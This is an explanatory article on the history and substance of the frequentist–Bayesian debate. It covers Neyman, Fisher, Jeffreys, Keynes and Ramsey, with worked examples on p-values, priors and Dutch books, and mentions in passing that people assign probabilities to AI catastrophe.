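# The frequentist–Bayesian controversy and probabilities for AI catastrophe

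## What did frequentists and Bayesians disagree about?

Frequentist and Bayesian statistics are the two main schools of statistical inference, which means drawing general conclusions from limited data. Frequentists hold that a probability is a long-run frequency, and they judge a method by how often it errs in repeated use. Bayesians hold that hypotheses can have probabilities too, and that people should use Bayes' theorem to revise those probabilities in light of evidence. Statisticians argued over which view was right for most of the twentieth century, often angrily. The argument also matters outside statistics, because people put probabilities on things that have never happened, and some now do so for a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence (AI). Whether such a number means anything depends partly on what a probability is.

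### Two meanings of one word

Frequentists and Bayesians share nearly all their mathematics. Probabilities run from 0 to 1, and the probability that either of two incompatible events occurs is the sum of their probabilities. These axioms don't settle what the numbers measure, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistics* (2014) sorts the answers into two families. In the first, a probability is a feature of the world. For example, a coin has probability one half of landing heads if it lands heads half the time in a long series of tosses. In the second, a probability is a credence, which is a person's degree of belief in a claim. A common way to measure a credence is by betting. If someone would pay up to 70p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains tomorrow, their credence in rain is 0.7.

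Jerzy Neyman, the Polish statistician who did much to build frequentist theory, joked in *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics* (1977) that the first crook to load a die deserves the credit for discovering it. The crook must have noticed that the rate at which each face comes up is a stable property of the die, as measurable as its weight.

This view distinguishes randomness from ignorance. Neyman's example in an earlier paper, *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation* (1937), was the 1000th decimal of π. He did not know the digit (it is a 9), but it is fixed and no random process produces it, so the probability that it has any given value can only be 0 or 1. The same applied to the average income of Londoners in 1935. It either lay between £100 and £300 or it did not, and anyone who calculated a probability of, say, 0.8 had either made a mistake or was using a different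 theory of probability. If a lottery selects a digit of π, however, probabilities between 0 and 1 are possible because the lottery is random.

Neyman knew that the different theory was that of Harold Jeffreys, a Cambridge geophysicist and the leading Bayesian of the day. Jeffreys was willing to use existing economic knowledge to give the income claim a probability anywhere between 0 and 1. Bayesians use probability to express ignorance, whatever its source. Relations were civil enough at this point that Jeffreys communicated the 1937 paper to the Royal Society, and Neyman wrote in it that rival theories of probability could be equally legitimate, like Euclidean and non-Euclidean geometry.

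Frequentists refuse to assign probabilities to two kinds of claim that are easily confused. The first is a hypothesis, such as "this drug's true recovery rate is 50%." The true rate is fixed, so the hypothesis is not true on some occasions and false on others. Neyman made an exception when a random process had produced the unknown quantity, but he thought such cases were very rare. The later section on why leading statisticians rejected priors covers the history of this position.

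Frequentists and Bayesians disagreed about whether a *one-off event* can have a probability. Such an event has no series of cases in which to count how often it happens. Neyman quoted with approval the mathematician Richard von Mises, who insisted that his theory of probability had nothing to do with whether Germany would go to war with Liberia again. It is also unclear which group of similar cases a single event belongs to. A section below covers this reference class problem.

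A person can answer yes to one of these questions and no to the other. Some philosophers think of chance as a physical tendency, or propensity, so they accept that a single coin toss has a probability of landing heads, but they deny that a scientific hypothesis has a probability of being true. Bayesians generally answer yes to both questions, because a person can be more or less confident in either kind of claim.

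### Bayes' theorem

The theorem relates the probability of a hypothesis H, given data D, to the probability of the data, given the hypothesis:

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D)

The vertical bar means "given". P(H) is the *prior*, the probability of the hypothesis before taking the data into account. P(D | H) is the *likelihood*, the probability of the observed data if the hypothesis is true. P(H | D) is the *posterior*, the probability of the hypothesis given the data. P(D) is the probability of the data averaged over all the hypotheses under consideration, each weighted by its prior. Dividing by P(D) makes the posteriors add up to 1.

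Bayes' theorem is uncontroversial as algebra, since it follows in a line or two from the definition of conditional probability. Frequentists and Bayesians disagreed about whether P(H) means anything when H is a scientific hypothesis, and about where the number should come from.

The Stanford Encyclopedia works through a case adapted from a famous example. A student claims she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first, and she gets five cups out of five right. Suppose she is either guessing, with a 1/2 chance of being right on each cup, or has some skill, with a 3/4 chance, and that we start out doubtful, with a prior of 2/3 for guessing and 1/3 for skill. Five correct answers have a likelihood of 1/32, about 3%, if she is guessing, and 243/1024, about 24%, if she is skilled. Bayes' theorem then gives a posterior for skill of 243/307, or about 79%.

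That leaves a 21% probability that she is guessing. The 3% is the probability of five correct answers *if* she is guessing, and getting from 3% to 21% requires the prior. Much of the confusion over statistical tests comes from mixing up these two kinds of probability.

### One small trial, analysed both ways

Suppose half of all patients with an illness recover without treatment. Doctors give a new drug to 20 patients, a number they chose in advance, and 14 recover. Does the drug work?

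A frequentist first assumes that the drug does nothing, so that the recovery rate is still 50%. Under that hypothesis, all 1,048,576 possible sequences of recovery and non-recovery for the 20 patients are equally likely, and 60,460 of them, or 5.8%, contain 14 or more recoveries. The drug might also have done harm, and six or fewer recoveries would have been just as surprising, so frequentists usually double the figure, to 11.5%. This is the *p-value*, the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the tested hypothesis is true.

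By convention, many researchers reject a hypothesis when the p-value is 0.05 or less. With 20 patients, that means rejecting the hypothesis of a 50% recovery rate if 15 or more recover, or 5 or fewer. If the drug does nothing, this rule will wrongly reject the hypothesis in 4.1% of trials, which is its *false-positive rate*. Fourteen recoveries are one too few to reject the hypothesis, but the doctors cannot conclude that the drug is useless. If the true recovery rate were 70%, a trial of this size would reject the 50% hypothesis only 42% of the time.

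A statistician can run the same test on every other possible recovery rate. The rates it does not reject form a *confidence interval*, here from 46% to 88% by the standard exact method. Its defining property is *coverage*, which means that intervals made this way contain the true value in at least 95% of repeated uses. Neyman pointed out that this holds even when the uses are unrelated problems rather than repeated trials of one drug.

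In Neyman's theory, the 95% is how often the method would produce an interval containing the true rate if it were used many times. It isn't the probability that the true rate lies between 46% and 88%, because once the data have produced those two numbers, the true rate is either between them or it isn't.

A Bayesian needs a prior before starting. The simplest is a uniform prior, which treats every recovery rate from 0 to 100% as equally credible. If θ is the recovery rate, the likelihood of 14 recoveries and 6 failures is proportional to θ¹⁴(1 − θ)⁶. Since the prior is flat, the posterior has the same shape. It peaks at 70% and has an average of 68%. About 96% of it lies above a recovery rate of 50%, and the middle 95% runs from 48% to 85%. That range is a *credible interval*. Given the model and the prior, there is a 95% probability that the true rate lies inside it, which is how people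 want to interpret a confidence interval.

The 96% depends on the prior. Someone whose prior was concentrated around 50% (a Beta(10, 10) distribution) would be about 90% sure after the same trial that the drug helps. In the original 96% result, the remaining 4% is the probability that the drug makes recovery less likely, not the probability that it does nothing. A smooth prior gives zero probability to any single exact value, so a Bayesian who takes "exactly no effect" seriously has to give that possibility its own prior probability.

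The two intervals nearly coincide, as is common with a flat prior and simple data, so it is tempting to interpret one as the other. The temptation is strong enough that the American Statistical Association issued a formal warning. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) states in the second of its six principles that a p-value does not measure the probability that the hypothesis is true, so a p-value of 11.5% for the drug does not mean there is an 11.5% chance that the drug is useless.

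The misreading this warning addresses is common. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, from students to professional statisticians. In one study, only about 2% of Dutch students and researchers recognised that six statements about a confidence interval were all false, and experience made practically no difference. Some of the questionnaires had disputed or badly worded answers, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. But people consistently mistake a statement about the data, given a hypothesis, for a statement about the hypothesis. They want a Bayesian answer and read it into a frequentist result without having supplied a prior.

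Both analyses depend on their assumptions. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that a small p-value counts against the whole set of assumptions behind it. These include the assumptions that nobody broke the trial protocol and that nobody chose the result for publication because it looked good. The Bayesian calculation depends on the same assumptions and also on the prior.

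### Two standards of evidence

Behind the two calculations lie two evidential standards, that is, rules for what must be shown before data count as support for a claim.

Frequentists want a procedure with known error rates. Neyman and Pearson gave the classic statement of this standard in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933). They doubted that any probabilistic test could, by itself, give valuable evidence about whether a particular hypothesis was true. They instead offered a rule of behaviour, such that "in the long run of experience, we shall not be too often wrong". A test can fail by rejecting a true hypothesis or by accepting a false one, and lowering one risk usually raises the other. They compared this to a court, which must weigh convicting the innocent against acquitting the guilty, and left the balance to the investigator. Statisticians now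 use the term *operating characteristics* for a procedure's rates of right and wrong answers in each possible true state of the world.

The frequentist standard always involved judgement. Neyman acknowledged that which error matters more depends partly on the researcher's own attitudes. Researchers use this judgement when they design the procedure, but they don't have to state a degree of belief in the hypothesis.

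The Bayesian standard is that people should revise their stated beliefs coherently. Beliefs are *coherent* if they obey the axioms of probability. Someone with a credence of 0.7 that the drug works and 0.5 that it doesn't would pay £1.20 for two tickets, one worth £1 if the drug works and the other worth £1 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so they would lose 20p either way. Coherence rules this out, and Bayes' theorem then determines how each new result should change the beliefs. In *Bayesian Models and Methods in Public Policy and Government Settings* (2011), the American statistician Stephen Fienberg argued that the great advantage of the Bayesian approach is that it gives one consistent account of how to reason, and that frequentists have nothing equivalent.

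Each standard leaves out something the other side thinks essential. The doctor with 14 recoveries has to decide about this drug now, and an error rate over many imagined trials is not an opinion about whether it works. But coherence is easy to achieve. Someone who starts with a probability of zero that the drug works can follow every rule and still give it zero after a million recoveries, because zero times anything is zero.

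Members of each school also disagreed among themselves. Ronald Fisher, whose 1925 handbook taught a generation of scientists to use significance tests, treated a p-value as a measure of the evidence against a hypothesis in a particular case. Neyman rejected this "inductive reasoning" in favor of "inductive behavior", and they argued about it for decades. Researchers now often combine the two approaches, using Fisher's p-value with Neyman and Pearson's fixed threshold.

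Bayesians also disagree among themselves about priors. Subjective Bayesians, such as Bruno de Finetti, accept any coherent prior. Objective Bayesians, following Jeffreys, look for priors that rational people should share, for instance by spreading belief evenly when nothing favours one possibility over another.

The names "Bayesian" and "frequentist" date only from the twentieth century. Thomas Bayes was an English minister whose essay, published in 1763 after his death, contains essentially the uniform-prior calculation used on the 20 patients above. For most of the next two centuries people called the method "inverse probability". Fienberg (2006), in *When Did Bayesian Inference Become “Bayesian”?*, traced the first printed use of the adjective "Bayesian" to Fisher, who used it disparagingly in 1950. "Frequentist" appeared in a 1936 article by the philosopher Ernest Nagel, but it caught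 on only in the 1950s, as the Bayesians' term for non-Bayesians. By 1977 Neyman was using it to describe his own theory.

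## Why did leading statisticians refuse to give hypotheses a probability?

In 1900 statisticians routinely put probabilities on hypotheses. They used *inverse probability*, a method that the French scientist Pierre-Simon Laplace set out in 1774 and that Fisher learned as a student at Cambridge. By the late 1930s Fisher and Neyman, who agreed on little else, had both rejected it. They accepted Bayes' theorem itself but objected to priors that people chose for lack of information. Rafi (2018), in *Book Review*, quotes the statistician Erich Lehmann's judgement that both men would accept a prior based on substantial data.

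### Laplace's rule for ignorance

The word "inverse" refers to reasoning backwards, from effects to causes. When Laplace had no reason to think any possible cause more likely than another, he gave them all the same prior, a rule now called the *principle of indifference*. This rule makes the calculation easy, because with equal priors the posterior is proportional to the likelihood. When the unknown is a proportion, such as the share of swans that are white, the principle leads to the uniform prior from the drug trial above.

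Laplace also derived a *rule of succession*. If all n cases so far have had some feature, the next one will have it with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten swans, all white, that is 11/12. But as *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) explains, the same reasoning gives every universal law a probability of zero. The chance that the next m swans are all white is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), which shrinks towards zero as m grows, however large n is. In 1932 the British biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed assigning some of the prior probability to the law itself, and Jeffreys proposed much the same remedy a year later. If half the prior is assigned to "all swans are white" and the rest is spread uniformly over the possible proportions of white swans, ten white swans raise the probability of the law from 1/2 to 11/12.

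George Boole, John Venn and George Chrystal had already attacked the principle of indifference in the nineteenth century. People who analysed data kept using it, and Fienberg thinks this was largely because nobody had developed a systematic alternative.

### Fisher's objection

Fisher had a personal interest in the matter. In 1917 Karl Pearson, then the leading British statistician, and several colleagues wrongly accused him in print of using an inappropriate prior in a paper on correlation. Zabell (1992) reports that the charge particularly annoyed Fisher.

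He made his case in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics* (Fisher, 1922). Suppose that an event has happened once in three trials, and that p is the unknown proportion of trials in which it happens in the long run. Under the uniform prior, p has a 10% probability of being below 0.1. But nobody has to work with p. Fisher suggested using an angle θ instead, where

sin θ = 2p − 1

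As p goes from 0 to 1, θ goes from −90° to 90°. Each value of p corresponds to exactly one value of θ, so a person who knows nothing about p also knows nothing about θ. By the principle of indifference, they should then spread their belief evenly over θ. This gives p a prior proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is highest near 0 and 1. Under this prior, p has a 20% probability of being below 0.1.

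The posteriors also differ. The uniform prior in p gives a posterior proportional to p(1 − p)², with mean 0.40. The uniform prior in θ gives one proportional to p^(1/2) × (1 − p)^(3/2), with mean 0.375. Two people who have the same data and started out equally ignorant therefore get different answers if one expresses that ignorance as a uniform prior in p and the other as a uniform prior in θ.

The gap is small here, with means of 0.68 and 0.69 for 14 recoveries among 20 patients, and more data would make it smaller. But Fisher objected to the method itself, because Laplace's followers were deriving exact knowledge about p from an assumption of complete ignorance, and the result wasn't even unique. He made a similar point about separate hypotheses. If X and Y explain a result equally well, the principle gives each a probability of 1/2. If somebody then notices that X comes in two versions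 that make identical predictions, there are three hypotheses and the probability of X rises to 2/3, although nobody has learned anything about the world.

Aldrich (2008), in *R. A. Fisher on Bayes and Bayes' Theorem*, notes that two later statisticians, Anthony Edwards and Stephen Stigler, thought that Bayes's own argument for the uniform prior escapes the objection about scales. Bayes argued from the number of successes, which doesn't change when p is relabelled as θ. Before three trials, someone who knows nothing might consider 0, 1, 2 and 3 successes equally likely, at 1/4 each, and a uniform prior on p implies this. A uniform prior on θ instead implies 5/16 each for 0 and 3 successes, and 3/16 each for 1 and 2. But the argument only covers proportions, and a critic can still ask why ignorance should make the counts equally likely.

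Fisher's objection also rested on his definition of probability as the proportion of cases in an imaginary infinite population. On that definition, equal priors for hypotheses X and Y would mean that someone had picked our universe at random from a collection of universes, with X true in half of them. Egon Pearson, Karl's son, tested Laplace's assumption by experiment, and Fisher discussed the attempt in *Bayes' Theorem and the Fourfold Table*. Fisher was happy to use a real population of populations as a prior if its make-up was known, but he thought such cases trivial. In his 1925 handbook he wrote that inverse probability "is founded upon an error, and must be wholly rejected".

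### What Fisher put in its place

Fisher argued in *Inverse Probability* (1930) that inverse probability had survived so long because its critics had offered no other theory of how people learn from experience. He offered three things in its place.

Fisher's main replacement was likelihood, which he had named and defined in the 1922 paper. After one success in three trials, the likelihood of p is proportional to p(1 − p)². It is highest at p = 1/3, where it is 4.6 times as high as at p = 0.8. On the θ scale, the peak is at the angle corresponding to p = 1/3 and the ratio is still 4.6, so the objection about scales doesn't apply. The method of *maximum likelihood* chooses the value at the peak. But likelihoods can't be added the way probabilities can. Fisher compared the likelihood of "A or B" to the height of "Jackson or Johnson", which means nothing until you know which man it is. A scientist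 can therefore use likelihood to compare single values of p, but not to say how probable it is that p lies between 0.2 and 0.5.

Fisher recommended testing hypotheses with p-values, which need no prior. He insisted that an experiment could disprove the *null hypothesis* (the hypothesis under test, usually that there is no effect) but never prove it.

Scientists still wanted to know how probable it was that the true value of a quantity lay in a given range. In the 1930 paper Fisher presented the *fiducial argument*, which he believed could tell them this without a prior. His example was a correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two quantities move together. Four pairs of measurements give a correlation of 0.99, and the question is how low the true correlation in the population might be.

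If the true correlation were 0.765, one sample in twenty would give a correlation above 0.99. Fisher had a table that paired every possible sample correlation with a true correlation in this way. If a scientist looks up the paired value for every sample they ever take, the true correlation will be below that value in exactly 5% of cases, whatever the true correlations are. All of this is correct. Fisher then concluded that, for the sample with a correlation of 0.99, there was a 5% probability that the true correlation was below 0.765.

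The last step is the weak one, because the 5% is a rate across samples of every kind, and the scientist has one particular sample. Fisher himself pointed out that, with a suitable prior, the true correlation could be below 0.765 in 10% of the cases where the sample correlation was exactly 0.99. He saw no contradiction, because the two percentages refer to different sets of cases. They do, but a scientist who has observed a correlation of 0.99 wants the percentage for the cases where the sample correlation is 0.99.

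The argument got into worse trouble when there were several unknowns. Suppose that someone measures 100 quantities, each with a random error whose standard deviation is 1, and that all the true values happen to be zero. The squares of the readings will add up to about 100. By the fiducial argument, each true value has a normal distribution centred on its reading, and it follows that the squares of the true values add up to about 200, give or take 25. They actually add up to zero. (A Bayesian who puts a flat prior on each of the 100 quantities gets the same absurd answer, so the example counts against careless use of the principle of indifference too.)

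Fisher defended fiducial probability for the rest of his life, changing his justification for it over time, but few statisticians accepted it. Neyman (1956) wrote of the theory's "notorious multitude" of paradoxes. In 1957 the British Bayesian Dennis Lindley published a counterexample to Fisher's claim that fiducial probabilities obey Bayes' theorem.

### The exchange with Jeffreys, 1932–34

Jeffreys came to the subject through his work on earthquakes, whose waves he wanted to use to study the Earth's interior. Seismologists thought the standard travel times for these waves were wrong by as much as 30 seconds, according to the historian David Howie in *The Fisher–Jeffreys Exchange, 1932–1934* (2002). In 1932 Jeffreys sent the Royal Society a paper on errors of measurement, and the mathematician Edmund Whittaker recommended publishing it in his referee's report (1932).

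The paper dealt with readings that scatter around a true value in a normal, or bell-shaped, pattern. The scientist knows neither the true value nor σ, the standard deviation of the scatter. Jeffreys proposed a prior for σ proportional to 1/σ, so that σ is as likely to be between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100. To justify this prior, he claimed that, given only the first two readings, a third has a 1/3 probability of falling between them, however far apart they are. He said that only the 1/σ prior gives this result.

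Fisher's answer reached the Society that November. Fisher (1933) wrote that Jeffreys only purported to resolve the basic difficulty with inverse probability, and he restated the argument in terms of frequencies.

It is false as a claim about frequencies. If someone repeatedly takes three new readings, the last will fall between the other two a third of the time, because each of the three is equally likely to be in the middle. But if the first two readings stay fixed, the frequency depends on the gap between them. If σ is 1 and the first two readings are 0.05 on either side of the true value, 4% of third readings will fall between them. If they are 2 on either side, 95% will.

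Jeffreys protested in his reply, *Probability, statistics, and the theory of errors* (1933), that he meant probability, not frequency. A person who has no idea how large σ is cannot tell whether a gap is wide or narrow, so the gap's size should not affect their answer.

This is a good defence of the claim that the probability is the same for every gap, but it does not show that this probability is 1/3. A prior proportional to 1/σ² also gives the same probability for every gap, but the value is 1/2, and a uniform prior on σ gives 0. In *Theory of Probability*, Jeffreys (1948) admitted that he had slipped without noticing from a statement about repeated sets of three readings to one about two given readings. He still believed in the 1/σ prior but accepted that he needed other arguments for it.

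This reflected a disagreement about what science needs probability for. Jeffreys began his reply by pointing out that when scientists observe a result that a theory implies, they trust the theory to predict new results, although deductive logic doesn't justify this. His book gave the example of a falling body. However many times someone measures its position, infinitely many laws will fit the measurements exactly but disagree about every other moment. Physicists pick the simplest law, and sailors trust their ships to predictions made in the same way. Jeffreys thought a theory of probability had to explain why this is reasonable, so it had to give probabilities to laws.

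Fisher agreed that scientists can learn general truths from particular cases, but in *The Logic of Inductive Inference* (1935) he denied that probability could express every kind of uncertain conclusion. He wanted probability to describe something objective, and he thought it was the right measure for predicting a sample from a known population. For drawing conclusions about a population from a sample, he recommended likelihood instead.

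Jeffreys later described the exchange as "full of misunderstandings on both sides", and regretted that he had not read some of the relevant statistics. He thought Fisher had mistaken a formal way of stating ignorance for a claim about a known frequency. Lane (1980), in *Fisher, Jeffreys, and the Nature of Probability*, was harsher on Fisher, and thought he had rejected some parts of the Bayesian theory and failed to understand others.

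### Rules of behaviour

Fisher's method did not explain why a scientist should use one test rather than another, and Neyman and Egon Pearson set out to fill that gap. Pearson got the clue from a letter by the brewery statistician William Gosset. Gosset wrote that even a tiny p-value does not by itself disprove a hypothesis, but it becomes a reason to doubt it if some other hypothesis would make the data reasonably probable. A test therefore needs an alternative hypothesis, and it can then go wrong in two ways, by rejecting a true hypothesis or by accepting a false one. In 1930 Neyman saw that the best test could be defined as the one that accepts a false hypothesis least often, given a fixed rate of rejecting a true one. In 1933 he and Pearson proved that, for two exactly stated hypotheses, the best test rejects the first when the data are sufficiently more probable under the second.

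Suppose the recovery rate among the 20 patients is either 50% or 70%, and the doctors reject 50% when 15 or more patients recover. If the rate is 50%, they will wrongly reject it 2.1% of the time, and if it is 70%, they will detect it about 42% of the time, as before. Neyman and Pearson proved that no other test with the same false-positive rate detects a 70% rate more often.

Fourteen patients recovered, so by this rule the doctors should not reject a recovery rate of 50%. Yet 14 recoveries are five times as probable if the true rate is 70% as if it is 50%. Neyman would see no conflict, because the rule is only a guide to how the doctors should act.

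Neyman treated estimation the same way when he introduced confidence intervals in 1937. In the correlation example, his method gives the same limit as Fisher's, 0.765. Limits calculated this way are below the true correlation 95% of the time, but Neyman, unlike Fisher, would not give a probability that this particular limit was below it.

Fisher was friendly to Neyman and Egon Pearson at first. He read their 1933 paper before publication, found a mathematical slip in it and recommended it to the Royal Society. Relations soured after University College London split Karl Pearson's old department in two, putting Egon Pearson in charge of statistics and Fisher in charge of genetics. They also disagreed about evidence. Fisher thought a p-value of 0.0001 was much stronger evidence than one of 0.049, but a rule that rejects at 0.05 leads to the same action in both cases. Since he thought no experiment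 could prove a null hypothesis, he also saw little value in a theory about the risk of wrongly accepting one. He attacked the idea in 1955, and Neyman remarked in his reply that Fisher had mentioned him more often than anyone else, with "the more expressive invectives".

### Jeffreys's reply

Jeffreys's fullest answer to both schools was *Theory of Probability*, which first came out in 1939. In the second edition he added a response to Fisher's objection about scales, a recipe for priors that gives equivalent results on every scale:

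prior for θ ∝ √I(θ)

Here θ can be any unknown quantity, and ∝ means "is proportional to". I(θ) is the *Fisher information*, which measures how sharply the probabilities of the data change when θ changes slightly. Switching from θ to another scale φ multiplies the information by (dθ/dφ)², and so multiplies its square root by the size of dθ/dφ. A probability density must change by the same factor, so people who apply the recipe to θ end up with the same beliefs as people who apply it to φ.

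For a proportion p, each trial carries information of 1/(p(1 − p)), so Jeffreys's rule gives a prior proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)). Fisher had got the same prior by spreading belief evenly over his angle, and had used it to show that the principle of indifference was arbitrary. Jeffreys now had a reason to prefer that prior. After one success in three trials, it gives an estimate of 0.375 for p.

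The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had based probability on each person's willingness to bet, and Keynes had doubted that every probability could be compared with every other. Jeffreys instead wanted priors that any rational person could share, but he wrote that he was not satisfied that his rule for choosing them was the only one possible, or even the best. The rule fails in the problem he had argued about with Fisher. Applied to the true value and σ together, it gives a prior proportional to 1/σ², which leads to a probability of 1/2 that the third reading falls between the first two. Jeffreys had said he could not accept that result, and he kept the 1/σ prior for this problem. Fienberg calls a prior that expresses ignorance the "statistical holy grail" and observes that every proposed method of finding one has provoked papers pointing out its inconsistencies.

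To test a law, Jeffreys gave a substantial prior probability, often 1/2, to the simple hypothesis that an effect is exactly zero, and calculated how far the data raised or lowered that probability. He did not use a smooth prior expressing complete ignorance, because it would have given that hypothesis a probability of zero. With his method, evidence could support a hypothesis as well as count against it. He thought the frequentists had made such support impossible.

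Jeffreys also famously complained that p-values can lead scientists to reject a true hypothesis because it failed to predict results that never happened. In the drug trial, the probability of exactly 14 recoveries is 3.7% if the drug does nothing. The rest of the 11.5% p-value comes from results that didn't occur, namely 15 or more recoveries, or 6 or fewer. A frequentist can reply that the probability of the exact result is no use alone, because in a trial with 1,000 patients even the most likely result, 500 recoveries, has a probability of only 2.5%. Jeffreys instead compared the probability of the actual result under each hypothesis, which requires a stated alternative.

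Jeffreys's main example of why an alternative matters was the law of gravitation. Astronomers always knew of some motions that Newton's law did not fit. Jeffreys wrote that a modern significance test would therefore have rejected it at every point in its history, leaving them with no law. They kept it, and its predictions went on improving for centuries. By the time they adopted Einstein's modification, observations agreed with Newton's law 300 times as well as Newton ever knew.

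Neyman and Pearson did require an alternative hypothesis, and Jeffreys gave them some credit for that. But the chance that a test misses a real effect depends on the size of the effect, which nobody knows in advance. To calculate the overall risk, a scientist would have to average over the possible sizes, weighted by how often each occurs, and that requires a prior. Jeffreys also showed that a fixed 5% threshold cannot minimize the total number of mistakes, because the threshold should get stricter as the sample grows. The Jeffreys–Lindley paradox, covered in a later section, is closely related.

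Although Jeffreys and Fisher disagreed about inverse probability, their methods usually led to the same decisions in practice. Jeffreys reworked many problems that others had analysed with Fisher's tests and had not yet found one where the decision came out differently. He concluded that Fisher, despite denouncing inverse probability, had made better use of it than many people who professed to believe in it.

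## Can every uncertainty be given a number?

Laplace and Jeffreys assumed that every uncertain claim has a probability between 0 and 1. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the Cambridge economist John Maynard Keynes held, as Jeffreys later did, that a probability is the degree of belief a rational person should have. But he thought that many probabilities have no numerical value, and that people can't even rank some of them.

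### Probability as a logical relation

For Keynes, a probability links a conclusion to the evidence for it. Calling a claim probable without mentioning any evidence is like calling a town three miles away without saying from where. New evidence gives the claim a new probability, but the old one is still correct relative to the old evidence. People have different evidence, but Keynes thought logic determines how strongly given evidence supports a given conclusion, so if two people have the same evidence and different degrees of belief, at least one of them is wrong.

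Logic supplies a number only in special cases. Peden (2021) explains in *Probability and arguments* that the alternatives must exclude one another and have the same logical form, the evidence must favour none of them, and they must not be divisible into further alternatives of the same kind. For example, the probability of drawing the ace of spades at random from a full pack is 1/52. Keynes added the rule about splitting to repair the principle of indifference for cases like Fisher's hypothesis X, which comes in two versions.

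Most everyday arguments don't meet these conditions. Suppose the barometer is high but the clouds are black. Keynes argued that sometimes rain is then neither more likely than not, nor less likely than not, nor exactly as likely as not. In such cases he thought it rational to decide on a whim whether to take an umbrella and not waste time debating it. He compared probability to similarity. A book bound in red morocco leather resembles both one in blue morocco and one in red calf, but there may be no answer to which it resembles more.

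Insurers seemed to be a counterexample, since Lloyd's of London would quote a price for almost any risk. In August 1912 it charged 60% of the sum insured for cover against Woodrow Wilson becoming US president, 30% for William Taft and 20% for Theodore Roosevelt. These rates add up to 110%, so a broker who sold equal amounts of all three policies was sure of a 10% profit, whatever the real probabilities were. Keynes concluded that an insurer only needs to know that the probability is below the price.

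Keynes also discussed a 1911 court case. The *Daily Express* had run a beauty contest with 6,000 entrants, 50 finalists and 12 prizes, and one finalist sued because she had not been given a fair opportunity to attend the last round. A judge put the average finalist's chance of a prize at about one in four. But this finalist had come top of her district, and the winners depended on the taste of one man, Seymour Hicks. Keynes thought the court got its number by ignoring evidence that nobody knew how to measure.

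### Weight of evidence

Keynes also noticed that two probabilities can be equal even when one rests on much more evidence. For example, one urn is known to contain equal numbers of black and white balls, while another contains them in unknown proportions, with nothing to favour either colour. The probability of drawing a white ball is 1/2 in both cases, but there is more relevant evidence about the first urn. Keynes called the amount of relevant evidence the *weight* of an argument. Relevant new evidence can raise or lower a probability, but it always increases the weight. In his metaphor, probability measures the difference between the favourable and unfavourable evidence, and weight measures their sum.

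A conclusion with more weight isn't more likely to be true, since its probability already measures that. Keynes therefore struggled to say what weight is for. He found it plausible that people should consider it when they make decisions, but he couldn't think of a clear example and wasn't sure the idea had much practical significance. He also saw no principle for deciding when to stop collecting evidence and act.

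### Ramsey's objections

Frank Ramsey reviewed the *Treatise* in January 1922, as a second-year undergraduate at Cambridge. *Ramsey and Keynes revisited* (Gerrard, 2023) describes two of his complaints. Ramsey saw no logical relation of any degree between "my carpet is blue" and "Napoleon was a great general". He also argued that failing to find a numerical value for a probability doesn't prove that it has none, because people might lack the insight to find it. Gerrard thinks the first complaint was misplaced, because Keynes had allowed that some pairs of statements have no probability relation.

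Four years later, Ramsey (1926) attacked the relations themselves in *Truth and Probability*, writing that "there really do not seem to be any such things". He could not perceive them, and he suspected that nobody else could, because people agreed so little about particular cases. People did agree that a tossed coin has probability 1/2 of landing heads, but none of them could state exactly what evidence this was relative to. A logical relation should be easiest to see between the simplest statements, such as "this is red" and "that is blue", but nobody could name the probability relating them. Ramsey compared this to a world in which everyone knew the laws of geometry but no one could tell whether a given object was round or square.

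This exposes a practical weakness in Keynes's theory, though it doesn't prove that the relations don't exist. If two people's judgements differ, the theory implies that at least one is wrong but gives no way to find out which. Keynes had partly admitted this weakness when he wrote that his rules all depend at some point on direct judgement.

### Measuring belief by action

Ramsey proposed to measure people's actual beliefs by how far they are prepared to act on them. He rejected intensity of feeling as the measure, since people feel almost nothing about the things they take most for granted.

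His example was a traveller at a crossroads who thinks one road is probably right, sets off along it, and sees someone across the fields who could give directions. How far out of the way is it worth walking to ask? Let p be the traveller's credence that the road is right, r the value of reaching the right place, w the value of reaching the wrong one, and f(d) the cost of walking a distance d. Not asking risks a loss of r − w with probability 1 − p, so the longest walk worth making satisfies

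f(d) = (r − w)(1 − p), or p = 1 − f(d)/(r − w)

If the right destination is worth £10 more than the wrong one, and the traveller would accept at most £2 worth of trouble to ask the way, p is 0.8. The same equation partly answers Keynes's question about when to stop collecting evidence. A traveller should stop when the next inquiry costs more than it can be expected to save.

The older way to measure someone's belief was to offer them bets. Ramsey thought this fundamentally sound but inexact, because an extra pound matters less to the rich, some people enjoy gambling, and the offer of a bet may change someone's opinion. He therefore replaced money with outcomes that people care about. He first looked for a claim whose truth doesn't matter to the person and which they believe to degree 1/2, meaning they don't mind which side of a bet on it they take. Bets on that claim give a scale for how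 much the person values different outcomes. Suppose a week in Rome scores 100 on this scale, a week in Brighton 70 and a week at home 0. If they are indifferent between Brighton for certain and a gamble that gives Rome if it rains tomorrow and home if it doesn't, their credence in rain is 0.7.

Ramsey didn't claim great precision for this. He compared working out the mathematics in full to calculating a result to seven decimal places when it was only valid to two.

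### The Dutch book

Ramsey then argued that rational degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability. Suppose someone will pay 60p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains tomorrow, and 60p for another that pays £1 if it doesn't. If a bookmaker sells them both tickets, the buyer spends £1.20 and gets back only £1, whether or not it rains, a sure loss of 20p. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is now called a *Dutch book*.

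Prices can also be too low. If the same person valued each ticket at 40p and would sell at that price, the bookmaker could buy both for 80p and collect £1. To avoid a certain loss whether buying or selling, the person must set prices for rain and no rain that add up to exactly £1. The other laws of probability follow from similar bets. For example, a ticket on Wilson and a ticket on Taft together pay the same as a single ticket on "Wilson or Taft", so the pair should cost the same as the single ticket.

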